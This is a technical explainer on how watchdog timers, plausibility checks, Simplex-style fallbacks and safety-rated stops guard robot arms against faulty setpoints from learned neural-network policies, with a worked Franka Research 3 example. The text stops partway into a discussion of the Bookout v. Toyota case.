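# Watchdogs and plausibility checks on setpoints from learned robot policies

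## How a learned policy's setpoints reach the motors, and how they go wrong

A learned policy is a neural network that turns camera images, the robot's own joint readings and often a written instruction into motion commands. It usually runs on an ordinary computer with a graphics processor (GPU). This policy computer has no safety rating. The policy outputs a stream of setpoints, which are target positions, velocities or torques for the robot's joints and tool. The stream can stop, fall behind, contain nonsensical values or direct the robot into a collision, so engineers have other controllers check it.

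A watchdog is a timer that triggers a stop or reset if an expected signal does not arrive in time. A plausibility check tests whether a value could be right, given known limits, earlier values or other measurements. Engineers used both long before robots ran neural networks, but the definition of "plausibility check" is a recent addition to ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related machine controls. IBF's *New Standard EN ISO 13849-1:2023*, a clause-by-clause comparison with the 2016 edition, lists no earlier counterpart for it.

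Two more controllers are downstream of the policy computer. The motion controller is the real-time computer that turns setpoints into motor currents. Its checks have no safety rating unless the manufacturer states one. The safety controller is a separately designed and assessed device that can stop the robot whatever the other computers do.

### The running example (invented)

The robot cell in this example is invented except for the arm's limits, which come from Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* for the Franka Research 3, a seven-joint research arm. Each inference of the policy produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future setpoints. A chunk holds 50 joint positions at 50 Hz, or one second of motion. The policy replans every 0.5 s, so the arm normally executes 25 setpoints before a new chunk replaces the rest. Inference takes 100 ms. An interpolator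 fills the 20 ms gaps between setpoints with one command per millisecond (1 kHz). A person sometimes reaches into the workspace to move a part.

| Joint | Position range (rad) | Top speed (rad/s) | Largest step in 20 ms (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.9007 to 2.9007 | 2.62 | 0.052 |
| 2 | −1.8361 to 1.8361 | 2.62 | 0.052 |
| 3 | −2.9007 to 2.9007 | 2.62 | 0.052 |
| 4 | −3.0770 to −0.1169 | 2.62 | 0.052 |
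| 5 | −2.8763 to 2.8763 | 5.26 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.4398 to 4.6216 | 4.18 | 0.084 |
| 7 | −3.0508 to 3.0508 | 5.26 | 0.105 |

The last column is calculated as top speed times 20 ms. All seven joints share an acceleration limit of 10 rad/s² and a limit of 5000 rad/s³ on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

### From camera image to motor current

According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a vision-language-action model, which takes a written instruction as well as camera images, needs 50 to 300 ms for one pass, while joint servos expect a target at 50 Hz or faster. Chunks bridge that gap, because the robot can execute one chunk of setpoints while the network computes the next. However, the executed part of a chunk does not respond to new images. If something disturbs the arm halfway through, only the servos react, and they hold the commanded positions whether or not that is appropriate.

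*Same Path, Less Time* (2026) expresses the delay in control steps as *d* = ⌈(*T*_VL + *K*·*T*_step)/Δ*t*⌉, rounded up to a whole step. *T*_VL is the time for one pass of the vision-language part, *T*_step is the time for one pass of the action-generating part, *K* is the number of those passes, and Δ*t* is the control period. In the running example, 100 ms of inference at a 20 ms period is a delay of five steps, during which the arm keeps moving. Even without a fault, the last setpoint the arm plays from a chunk executes about 0.6 s after the camera frame it was computed from. A hand moving at 1 m/s covers 60 cm in that time.

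Software converts the network's raw output into commands. *Language-Forcing* (2026) describes a humanoid setup with timing close to the running example (48-step chunks at 50 Hz, a new chunk every 0.4 s, 91 ms mean latency on a desktop GPU). Its software first scales the joint targets back to physical units and puts them in the tracking controller's joint order. It then normalises the rotation values and clamps the hand commands to between 0 and 1. Each step is a few lines of code and could contain a bug.

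The next step is interpolation, and the simplest kind is straight-line. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) splits each 40 ms action into five even sub-steps to suit a UR3 arm that takes commands at 125 Hz. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) fits a cubic spline per joint to go from 15 Hz to 50 Hz, since the raw outputs would exceed velocity and acceleration limits. The choice of method matters on the Franka arm because straight-line interpolation gives constant speed within each 20 ms interval and a sudden change of speed at its end. With commands at 1 kHz and an acceleration limit of 10 rad/s², a joint's speed may change by only 0.01 rad/s from one command to the next. Straight-line interpolation will therefore break the limit in almost any real motion unless a filter smooths it afterwards.

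*SAIL* (2025) describes the several stages a setpoint passes through on a real Franka arm. Chunks arrive at a variable rate, and a small separate computer schedules and interpolates them at 100 Hz. Another controller then computes torques, which the arm's own controller receives at 500 Hz. Franka Robotics' *libfranka*, the client library for the arm's research interface, supports control loops at the higher native rate of 1 kHz.

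The motion controller applies its own checks at the end of the path. If a commanded position, velocity, acceleration or jerk leaves the permitted range, the Franka controller aborts the motion immediately. It also adjusts trajectories that violate recommended conditions, so the arm does not always follow exactly what the policy sent. The permitted speed shrinks near the end of a joint's travel. Fraunhofer's *Joint velocity violation when at joint limits*, an issue report from a project in which a human operator controlled the robot instead of a policy, describes aborts for this reason. For torque commands, Franka Robotics lists only one necessary condition, a maximum rate of change of 1000 Nm/s. A designer who switches from position commands to torque commands therefore loses the limits on commanded velocity and acceleration.

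### Where the safety controller sits

The safety controller is separate from this path. It takes inputs from emergency stops, enabling switches, protective sensors and its own monitoring of the arm, and it acts on the brakes and motor power without needing to read setpoints. Franka Robotics' *Product Manual Franka Research 3* (2024) lists three ways for it to stop the arm. A category 0 stop removes motor power and applies the brakes immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the arm under motor control and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brakes the arm under motor control, but leaves the power on and monitors that the arm stays still. Any of these stops can serve as the safe state, which is the condition the robot is put in when a check fails.

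The manufacturer rates these stops at PL d, Category 3. A Performance Level (PL) grades how reliably a control system carries out a safety function, from a (lowest) to e. The grade depends on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour (ISO, 2010, technical report 23849), as does the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), the corresponding grade in IEC 62061, the other main standard for machine controls. Machinery uses SIL 1 to SIL 3, and a clause in ISO 13849-1 relates the two scales. The category describes the system's architecture; in Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function.

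The manual's list of safety functions does not include the motion controller's aborts, and Franka Robotics warns integrators not to rely on features without a safety rating. An assessor can easily miss this because the interface documentation describes the limits that these aborts enforce as "strict safety and feasibility requirements".

A learned policy cannot control the arm through the research interface while safety-rated monitoring of Cartesian position, Cartesian speed or joint position is active. In the running example, this rules out using a safety-rated speed limit to respond to a reaching hand. A light curtain or scanner can still be connected to one of the arm's safe inputs, since the default configuration responds to an open input with a monitored standstill. These details come from the Franka Research 3 manual for system version 5.3.1. The arm has also shipped with the manual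 for a sister model, the Franka Production 3, and Franka Robotics' *FR3 certification remarks* caution that research use, especially through the research interface, may deviate from that manual.

### Why the policy computer gets no safety credit

Giving a component safety credit means counting on it when calculating the performance level (PL) of a safety function. The policy computer normally gets no credit, and most of the reasons would apply whatever software it ran.

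Complex electronics such as microprocessors do not generally qualify as "well-tried" components, according to *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), the guide to ISO 13849 from the German accident insurers' research institute. The guide gives three reasons: their failure behaviour is varied and partly unpredictable, nobody can fully control software errors or soft errors (bits that flip without lasting damage), and frequent changes to hardware and software make new design faults more likely. The third reason is a problem for a policy that is retrained every few weeks.

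Safety controllers also contain microprocessors, but they add safeguards such as a second channel, self-tests and a controlled software process. A typical policy computer has a single channel and no qualified tests. Under the standard, that leaves only Category B, the most basic architecture, which Hauke and colleagues rate at PL b at best. Running the policy twice on the same GPU and comparing the answers would not fix this, because redundant software on single-channel hardware does not generally tolerate a single hardware fault.

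The standard requires safety and non-safety software to be kept separate. Non-safety software must not overwrite safety variables, and where signals from the two are combined, the safety signal takes priority. The policy computer may therefore request motion, but permission to move must come from the safety system.

These rules rest on a distinction between random hardware failures and systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs when a part breaks, such as a memory chip, a fan or a solder joint. Engineers cannot predict when it will happen, but they can estimate how often. A systematic failure has a cause, such as a gap in the specification or a software bug, that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedure can remove. Every copy of the robot has the same flaw, and the failure recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a policy fails because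 its training data contained no human hands, the failure is systematic, and replacing the GPU will not prevent it.

Diagnostic coverage (DC) belongs to the random side. It is the detected dangerous failure rate divided by the total dangerous failure rate:

DC = Σλ_DD / Σλ_D

Here λ_D is the rate of failures that would disable the safety function, and λ_DD is the part of that rate that diagnostics detect. Neither sum includes wrong decisions made by healthy hardware. DC is low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%; anything under 60% counts as no coverage. In an invented example, a logic unit has 2,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, of which a watchdog and self-tests detect 1,700. Its DC is 85%, which is low, so the simplified calculation in ISO 13849-1 uses the bottom of that band, 60%. Hauke and colleagues regard a test as complete only when it brings about a safe state, which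 requires a working shutdown path.

### Six ways for a setpoint to be wrong

The receiver may see a setpoint stream that is silent, late, malformed, frozen or stale, discontinuous, or normal-looking but wrong. These are symptoms rather than causes. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the hypothetical example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the execution late or the grasp itself unsuitable, and the outcome alone does not identify which.

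After a policy computer stops sending setpoints, the arm can keep moving on those already queued. Setups like the one in *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* queue part of each chunk while the next inference runs in the background, which keeps motion smooth but makes a dead process harder to notice. Suppose the GPU driver hangs just after delivering a chunk. If the queue in the running example holds the full chunk on a separate machine, the arm keeps moving for a second, half a second after the replacement was due. If the queue is on the policy computer and the whole machine crashes, the commands stop within about a millisecond.

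Late setpoints arrive after the moment for which the policy computed them. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a small arm whose policy ran on a remote machine. The intended rate was 30 Hz, but later bench measurements ranged from 18.5 to 19.9 Hz. At that rate, ten actions meant to last a third of a second take more than half a second. The robot ran slowly but nothing crashed, and the paper does not present the slowdown as a fault.

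A malformed setpoint is one that cannot be a proper command at all, such as a not-a-number result, six values for seven joints, or degrees in place of radians. Values in the wrong joint order are also malformed, and conversions like the one in *Language-Forcing* have to get the order right every time. If a bug swaps joints 4 and 6 on the Franka arm, a range check always catches it because their position ranges do not overlap. But joints 1 and 3 have identical ranges, so a range check cannot detect a swap between them.

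In the fourth class, the setpoint arrives on time but is based on old data. A stale setpoint is harder to spot than a frozen stream, which repeats the same value, because its numbers keep changing. For example, if the camera driver stalls and keeps returning its last frame while the joint readings stay live, the policy keeps producing new chunks for an outdated scene. Some age is normal, as the 0.6 s in the running example shows, and designers sometimes accept more on purpose. *SAIL* realigns all its sensor data to the oldest of the latest readings, which makes the data consistent but less fresh. The designer therefore has to define "stale" by choosing a maximum age.

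Discontinuous setpoints are each acceptable alone, but consecutive ones are too far apart. They tend to occur where one chunk ends and the next begins, because nothing forces a new chunk to agree with the one still running. If the first setpoint of a new chunk puts joint 1 just 0.1 rad (under 6 degrees) from the last one executed, the arm would need 5 rad/s to get there in 20 ms, almost twice its limit. Even starting from rest, the joint needs at least 0.2 s to cover that distance and stop if it accelerates and brakes at 10 rad/s². Franka Robotics warns that non-smooth signals easily cause discontinuity errors and can make the robot unstable. Its client library offers optional signal processing to bring commands within limits. Policy designers also try to reduce the jumps between chunks. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* describes averaging overlapping chunks, choosing the candidate chunk most consistent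 with the motion so far, and freezing the setpoints that will run during inference while generating the rest to match.

A confidently wrong setpoint is valid, timely and smooth, but hazardous in the current scene. The cause is usually systematic, although silent data corruption (a wrong result from faulty hardware that raises no error signal) can produce the same symptom. In the running example, a person reaches in for a part, and the policy, which was trained without hands on the table, keeps moving the gripper towards the part. Joint 1 turns at 0.5 rad/s, a fifth of its permitted speed, so the gripper, 0.6 m from the joint's axis, moves towards the person's hand at 0.3 m/s. The command passes every watchdog, range check and rate limit on the path.

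## Choosing where each check runs and what it does on failure

Designers can put a setpoint check on the policy computer, in the motion controller or in the safety controller. The location determines what information the check has, whether it still works when the policy computer fails, and whether an assessor may count it as part of a safety function.

### Three places for a check

A check on the policy computer has access to the most information. It can use the camera images, the written instruction and the whole action chunk, so in the running example it can examine half a second of motion before the arm moves. *ActFovea* (2026) describes a monitor that needs this information to test whether the images and the proposed motion are consistent. The monitor can slow the arm, shorten the part of the chunk that runs, or hold the arm still. Simple numerical tests take microseconds on the same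 machine, but an ordinary operating system does not guarantee when they will run. The larger problem is that the check shares its processor, memory and power supply with the policy, so one crash can disable both. A check here can find a bad chunk early enough for the policy to replan, but a safety claim cannot rely on it.

The motion controller receives every command just before it becomes motor current. Running at 1 kHz, it can check 20 times between setpoints in the running example, and it can compare each command with the measured joint positions. It keeps working when the policy computer crashes. But it has no camera images, so it cannot tell a hand from a part. Its checks also normally lack a safety rating, so they don't count toward a performance level.

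The boundary between these two places is sometimes unclear. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a deployment guide for policies trained in simulation, puts its range, step and timeout checks in a C++ program "on robot computer", between the policy and the motor driver. If the policy also runs on that computer, the checks are no more independent than the policy's own code. Despite its title, the guide doesn't claim a safety rating, and it warns that its sample code is a prototype without a production safety loop.

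The safety controller usually has the least information, because it relies on its own sensors. It also reacts slowest, because the sensor, the network and the controller's cycle all add delay before braking starts. But it is independent of the other two computers and has a safety rating, so it should run the checks that must still work when those computers fail. Repeating a numerical test on the policy computer and in the motion controller is still sensible, because the second test also catches errors introduced after the first, such as a conversion bug in the interpolator.

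### The simplex architecture

In a simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller can override a complex, untrusted one. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state that controller can't recover from.

The Simplex architecture came from a problem with software upgrades. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories to be able to replace control software while the plant was running, even if the new software had bugs. For the architecture's first uses, they cite a 1992 paper on airborne radar and a 1993 paper on control systems. *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, a conference paper by the same three, reviews the architecture informally. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The Simplex architecture for safe online control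 system upgrades*, then examined the control questions and applied the architecture to a vapour deposition process. Sha published the general argument in 2001 as "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the architecture as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

In the 1995 report, Sha and colleagues reject the usual remedy of taking a majority vote among several computers running the same program, because every copy contains the same design error. They divide the machine's states into operational, hazardous and mishap states. A mishap state involves damage or injury, and the safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. Where a machine is not fail-safe, a "safety unit" runs the trusted controller. All communication between the untrusted software and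 other units passes through the safety unit, which otherwise could not keep that software within safe states. In one demonstration, audience members put arbitrary bugs into the software balancing an inverted pendulum, and Sha and colleagues report that control never became worse than the original.

The switching rule must allow for momentum. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. At speed *v* and maximum deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*). Joint 1 in the running example, at its top speed of 2.62 rad/s and braking at 10 rad/s², needs 0.34 rad to stop, ignoring the jerk limit. Its range ends at 2.90 rad, so the trusted controller must take over by 2.56 rad. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for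 Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes adding a margin for the greatest change possible in one time step. If the decision module acts once every 20 ms, this margin is about 0.05 rad and the switch moves to 2.51 rad.

The Simplex pattern works for a joint limit because the controller can measure the joint angle. To respond to a hand on the table, the decision module would need a sensor that detects hands. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the pattern to deep-learning components, notes that each use case needs its own switching rule. With Simplex, the designer doesn't have to prove that the policy is safe, but still has to prove that the trusted controller, the decision module and the switch are safe.

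The trusted controller and the decision module need hardware separate from the complex controller's. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that an operating-system fault could crash the trusted controller too. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) extended the protection to operating-system and processor faults in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*. *S3A* (2012) describes how that version moves the trusted controller and the decision module onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic the designer configures. The same reasoning supports a separate safety controller in a robot cell.

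### NVIDIA Halos and Agility's Digit

On 22 June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, a hardware and software safety package. Its computer, the IGX Thor, has a "Functional Safety Island", a redundant set of processors on the same chip as the GPU. According to NVIDIA's product brief, the island has its own power rail and clocks, and a separate safety microcontroller on the carrier board monitors faults and triggers responses. The system also runs heartbeats at several layers.

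All the ratings are the maker's claims. For random hardware failures, the brief describes the chip as "compatible up to" SIL 2 and the island as compatible up to SIL 3. NVIDIA's technical post about the launch calls the island "SIL 3 capable". This wording means a designer could use the part in a function at that level if the sensors, software and stopping path also qualify. It does not give a SIL to a policy running on the GPU. The brief's example architectures show the safety function and the machine's control system as separate blocks.

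The two launch documents also differ on how far outside assessment had gone. The technical post says assessments by TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland confirm compliance for both cars and robots, but the press release says TÜV Rheinland "is inspecting" the products for certification readiness. An assessor should rely on the press release until certificates exist for the exact versions.

Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is the first named user. It is building IGX Thor and the Halos Core operating software into its own system for detecting people. In June 2026 the software was in early access and Digit had not yet received its final third-party certification. Detecting people is a different task from checking setpoints, but it could stop a wrong motion that the policy outputs with high confidence and that every setpoint check would pass.

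NVIDIA also offers a design that uses cameras mounted around the workplace. According to Futurum Group's *How NVIDIA is Building a Critical Safety Layer for Physical AI*, an analyst's account, the design's "Safety Decision Maker" runs on the safety island. This resembles system-level simplex, except that the decision depends on AI perception elsewhere in the system. Even a reliable processor cannot respond to a person whom the perception software missed.

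### Rejecting a setpoint or holding the last one

The mildest response is to reject one setpoint and wait for the next. A controller should reject the values for all seven joints together, because moving six joints without the seventh takes the tool off its path. It must then reach the next setpoint without exceeding any joint's speed limit. Suppose joint 1 moves at 1.5 rad/s, or 0.03 rad per 20 ms interval. If the controller holds still for one interval, the next setpoint is 0.06 rad away, and reaching it in one interval would require 3 rad/s, which is above the joint's limit. Interpolating over 40 ms keeps the speed at 1.5 rad/s, which is possible because the chunk already contains the next setpoint. If the policy outputs changes in position instead of positions, a rejected value shifts the rest of the chunk by the missing amount.

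When no good setpoint arrives, the controller can hold the last one. UniLabSim lists this as one of two responses to a timeout; the other is to enter the controller's safe state. The result depends on the type of setpoint:

- Holding a position stops the arm, because the target no longer moves.
- Holding a velocity keeps it moving, since the position after time *t* is *q*₀ + *v*·*t*. In the running example, joint 1 continues at 0.5 rad/s and the gripper travels another 30 cm every second until a limit or an obstacle intervenes.
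- Holding a torque can be worse, because a constant net torque keeps accelerating the joint.

A timeout on a velocity interface should ramp the target down to zero. Position interfaces need a braking path too. If the position target freezes while joint 1 is moving at 0.5 rad/s, the command requires the joint to stop within 1 ms, a deceleration of 500 rad/s². This is fifty times the Franka limit, so the motion controller aborts. Braking at 10 rad/s² takes 50 ms and moves the gripper 7.5 mm further.

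Filling the gap with zeros is also unsafe, because a zero action can still move the robot. UniLabSim's helper code for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, multiplies each action by a scale factor and adds a default joint angle, so an action of all zeros would send the joints to their default posture. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) trains a policy to hold still, first converting zero physical motion into the scale that the network uses. It also keeps the gripper command unchanged, as does *ActFovea*, so that holding the arm does not open the gripper. A hold that the policy produces still comes from the unrated computer, so another controller must be able to stop the arm without relying on that computer.

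### Stop categories and drive functions

The three stops on the Franka arm follow IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines. It groups stops by whether the machine brakes under control and whether the motors keep their power. IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for safety functions in motor drives, provides a matching function for each:

| Stop category | What happens | Drive function |
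|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors ends immediately | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | The drive brakes the motors, then removes power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
| 2 | The drive brakes the motors, keeps power on and monitors standstill | Safe stop 2 (SS2), ending in safe operating stop (SOS) |

Safe torque off removes motor torque without braking, so a raised arm falls unless it has mechanical brakes. The choice of SS1 variant also matters to an assessor. In one variant, the drive checks that the motor is slowing down. In another, a timer removes torque after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has slowed.

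The choice of stop depends on what has failed. If the policy computer crashes, the motion controller can still brake, so a category 2 stop is usually enough and allows a quick restart. If the motion controller may be faulty, the designer cannot rely on it for a smooth stop, and the safety controller must be able to remove power.

Emergency stops, which people trigger, have stricter rules. According to Gao and colleagues, the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 generally requires them to be category 0 or 1, except where keeping the power on prevents another hazard and the system monitors standstill. A failed setpoint check should normally trigger a protective stop instead, with the emergency stop as an additional measure.

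### When stopping is hazardous

Some machines cannot safely stop at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in May 2016. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, returning it to level flight, which was its safe state.

A balancing humanoid has a similar problem, because it falls when the power goes off. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues built a work cell at Siemens around a Unitree G1. If a person crosses a light curtain, a safety-rated controller sends a wireless stop command, and the robot's balancing policy brings it to a standing halt. The robot also stands still if the connection fails. They quote a Siemens reference design in which sensing and decision-making together have about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous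 failures per hour. The humanoid's reaction to the stop command has no such figure, because an unrated onboard computer carries it out, so the whole function can't have a performance level, and they claim none. They tentatively liken the halt to a category 1 stop, but category 2 fits better unless the robot later removes power.

Even with a working balance controller, the robot may be unable to stop in the middle of a fast step. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate the probability that a stop started now would end in a stable stand, without a fall or forbidden collision. They simulate stops from different states and train a neural network to predict the results. If the predicted probability drops below a threshold, the robot stops while it still can. They ran the monitor on a real G1 as well as in simulation. Ding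 and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote that paper, concede that the monitor provides a probability and no guarantee that an assessor could certify.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds the option of a controlled fall for states in which forcing the robot to stay upright would be worse. Its method successfully stopped a simulated G1 from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, leaving about 6,500 without a successful stop. These results are per attempt and come from simulation, so they cannot replace a dangerous failure rate per hour.

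The standards do not yet settle how a robot should respond to a failed check. ISO (2025) treats the robot in ISO 10218-1:2025 as "an incomplete machine", so the maker's stop functions are only part of what an integrator must assess in the finished cell. Ding and colleagues read the 2025 edition as assuming that a robot is safe once it has stopped or lost power. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes actively balanced robots. The new standard is meant to cover both. ISO lists it as a committee draft under review, so its stop requirements can still change and a maker cannot yet claim conformity with a published standard.

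Stopping a fixed arm can also make matters worse. Gao and colleagues note that removing power may release a load. The gripper should therefore stay powered when the arm's motors lose power, or use a spring or self-locking mechanism to hold the part without power.

If the arm has pinned a person's hand against the table, holding the last setpoint keeps pressing on the hand. With a controller that acts like a spring of stiffness 2,000 N/m and a setpoint 5 cm beyond the point where the gripper met the hand, the arm pushes with 100 N for as long as it holds that setpoint. Resetting the target to the measured position removes this spring force. Brakes alone lock the arm in place and do not free the hand, so the cell also needs a tested retreat or a way for someone to move the arm manually. *ActFovea* allows one small reverse movement before a hold in high-risk cases, but reversing helps only if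 the path back is clear and the gripper has not closed around the hand.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) orders its fallbacks as stop, reverse, replan, then ask a human. It assumes that a tested braking manoeuvre is available in every permitted state. That is reasonable for many fixed arms, but the humanoid results show that a designer has to verify it for each machine. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends withdrawing a robot's permission to move at random points in its task and comparing its behaviour with an approved exit plan. In the running example, those points should include moments when the gripper is carrying a part or pressing it into place.

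### Latching and reset

A latched response stays in force until a release condition is met. An unlatched response ends as soon as the machine is back in a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues describe both for backup controllers. Rejecting one malformed setpoint can be unlatched, because the next one may be good. After repeated rejections, the controller should stop the arm and latch, since a faulty policy could otherwise make the arm stop and start indefinitely.

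Any stop by the safety controller should latch if a person may be in the danger zone. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, an operator must first clear the light curtain or release the emergency stop, then acknowledge the stop at a control panel. The person who resets the system needs a clear view of the whole danger zone. The policy computer must not be able to send the reset, because a restarted process has no information about who is standing beside the arm. The reset should only permit motion, and a separate command should be required to start it.

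The motion controller should delete any queued setpoints when it stops the arm, and the policy should plan again from new images and the measured joint positions. After a two-minute stop, the setpoints left in the old chunk are two minutes out of date, and the arm may have moved slightly while braking.

Designers should also record how often each response occurs. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting these rates alongside the collision rate, because a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly isn't much use.

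For the running example, these choices lead to the following assignment:

| Failure class | Check | Place | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Timer for the next chunk, with a second timer for individual setpoints | Motion controller | Brake to a standstill and latch; the safety controller removes power if the arm does not stop |
| Late | Planned execution time against arrival time | Motion controller | Drop expired setpoints; controlled stop if delays continue |
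| Malformed | Number of values, finite values, units, ranges and joint order | Policy computer, repeated in the motion controller | Reject all seven values; controlled stop after repeated failures |
| Frozen or stale | Age of the camera frame and joint readings behind each chunk | Policy computer attaches the times; motion controller checks them | Controlled stop, latched until fresh data return |
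| Discontinuous | Step from the last command and from the measured position | Motion controller | Reject the new chunk and finish the old one while it is still recent enough; then brake |
| Confidently wrong | Light curtain or scanner that detects the person, independent of the setpoint | Safety controller | Category 2 stop with monitored standstill; manual reset |

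## Detecting a policy computer that has stopped or fallen behind

A policy computer can crash, hang during inference or run too slowly. In each case the arm lacks fresh setpoints, and a watchdog can detect this without examining setpoint values. Which of these failures the watchdog detects depends on which part of the software sends the signal it expects, and on what that software must do before sending it.

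### Four kinds of watchdog

The simplest watchdog is a countdown timer with its own clock. The monitored program restarts the countdown each time it completes its main loop. If the program crashes or gets stuck, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog resets the processor. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, a chip maker's guide, gives the example of an interrupt routine (code that the hardware calls when an event occurs) that does not return in time. The timer should be on a separate chip, because a fault in the processor can also disable a watchdog on the same chip.

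When a watchdog resets a policy computer, it must also make the motion controller brake, because the arm may still have a queue of setpoints to execute. A reset alone may be enough for a small microcontroller whose outputs switch off when it restarts.

A simple timeout doesn't detect signals that arrive too early. Suppose the camera software in the running example returns an error, and the loop skips inference and starts again after 5 ms. The watchdog then receives 200 signals a second instead of two, so it never triggers. A windowed watchdog with a window of 0.4 to 0.6 s would trigger on the first early signal.

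Timing alone cannot show that the program did all its work. If the faulty loop waits out the rest of its half second before signalling, it passes the windowed watchdog without ever running the policy. Program-sequence monitoring catches this fault by having each routine leave a marker when it runs. The program signals the watchdog only if all the markers are present and in the right order. For a policy, the markers could cover reading the camera, reading the joints, running the network, converting the units and sending the chunk. A marker only shows that a routine ran, so a camera driver that keeps returning an old image still passes.

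A processor could also run every routine in order but calculate wrongly. A challenge-response watchdog gives the processor a number to transform and return within the time window. The MAX42500, an Analog Devices chip, uses an eight-bit number. The processor computes a new bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the first, third, fourth and fifth bits from the left are 1. It then shifts all the bits one place to the left, dropping the first, and adds the new bit on the right. For example, the correct answer to 10110010 is 01100101. The sequence passes through all 255 non-zero values before repeating, so a processor that keeps sending the same answer soon fails the check.

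This calculation normally runs on the main processor and does not test the GPU. To test the GPU too, a designer can make the answer depend on a small GPU calculation with a known result.

### What coverage each type can claim

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, limits the diagnostic coverage (DC) that a designer may claim for each way of monitoring a program's sequence (Part 2, Table A.10). ISO 13849-1 gives its own DC figures in Annex E.

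| Watchdog | Fault it adds | Maximum DC, IEC 61508-2 | DC, ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple timeout with separate clock | Program dead or stuck | Low (60%) | 60% |
| Windowed | Signals too early | Medium (90%) | No separate entry |
| Timing and program sequence | Routines missing or out of order | High (99%) | 90% |
| Challenge-response | Processor calculating wrongly | No separate entry | No separate entry |

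The percentages in the IEC column are Hauke and colleagues' values for low, medium and high. They consider the maximum a reasonable estimate when the designer implements the technique fully. Analog Devices suggests that a challenge-response watchdog can detect more than sequence monitoring, but says that only fault-insertion testing can validate a coverage claim for designs outside the standard.

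For sequence monitoring, the IEC tables give a diagnostic coverage of 99%, while ISO 13849-1 gives 90%. Hauke and colleagues refer readers of ISO 13849-1 to the IEC tables for further guidance, so a designer could argue for 99%, but an assessor should ask for the failure analysis behind that figure. The assessor should also ask for this analysis if a designer claims more than 60% for a windowed watchdog. Under ISO 13849-1, 60% is the cautious choice because a windowed watchdog still monitors only time.

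A good watchdog alone doesn't give a logic unit medium or high diagnostic coverage (DC) under ISO 13849-1. The designer needs at least one test each for changeable memory, fixed memory and the processing unit, and each test must reach 60%. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, the English version of the guide's previous edition, also point out that DC describes the unit under test, not the test equipment. A watchdog chip therefore has no DC of its own.

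The policy computer gets no safety credit even with the best watchdog, so for that computer the table is only a rough ranking of watchdog types by how much they can detect.

### Where the heartbeat comes from

A heartbeat is a signal that a process sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Sending it from a separate thread, which runs alongside the main loop, is an easy way to keep it regular, but that thread can keep running after the policy has stopped. For example, if inference waits forever for a GPU that no longer responds, the heartbeat continues and the watchdog does not trigger.

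The policy computer should send the heartbeat at the end of the inference loop, after it has sent the new chunk. A simpler option is to use the chunk itself as the heartbeat and let no other message restart the timer. Each chunk needs a sequence number so that a repeated copy of an old chunk does not restart the timer.

Some policies run as several processes, for example one for the cameras, one for the network and one for sending commands. These policies need a supervisor that sends the heartbeat only if it has received a signal from every process on time.

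*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two identical small computers detect people near a robot. The system combines heartbeats between the computers with electrical probing of the hardware. If one computer fails, the other maintains the protection while the first restarts. The design assumes a single fault, and a software bug present on both computers could stop both. The paper describes the design as a path towards PL d and does not claim certification.

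### The watchdog in *Bookout v. Toyota*

A lawsuit against Toyota shows what can happen when the watchdog signal comes from the wrong place. In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped down a motorway exit in Oklahoma and crashed. The driver, Jean Bookout, was seriously injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. In October 2013 a jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, reports that the company settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

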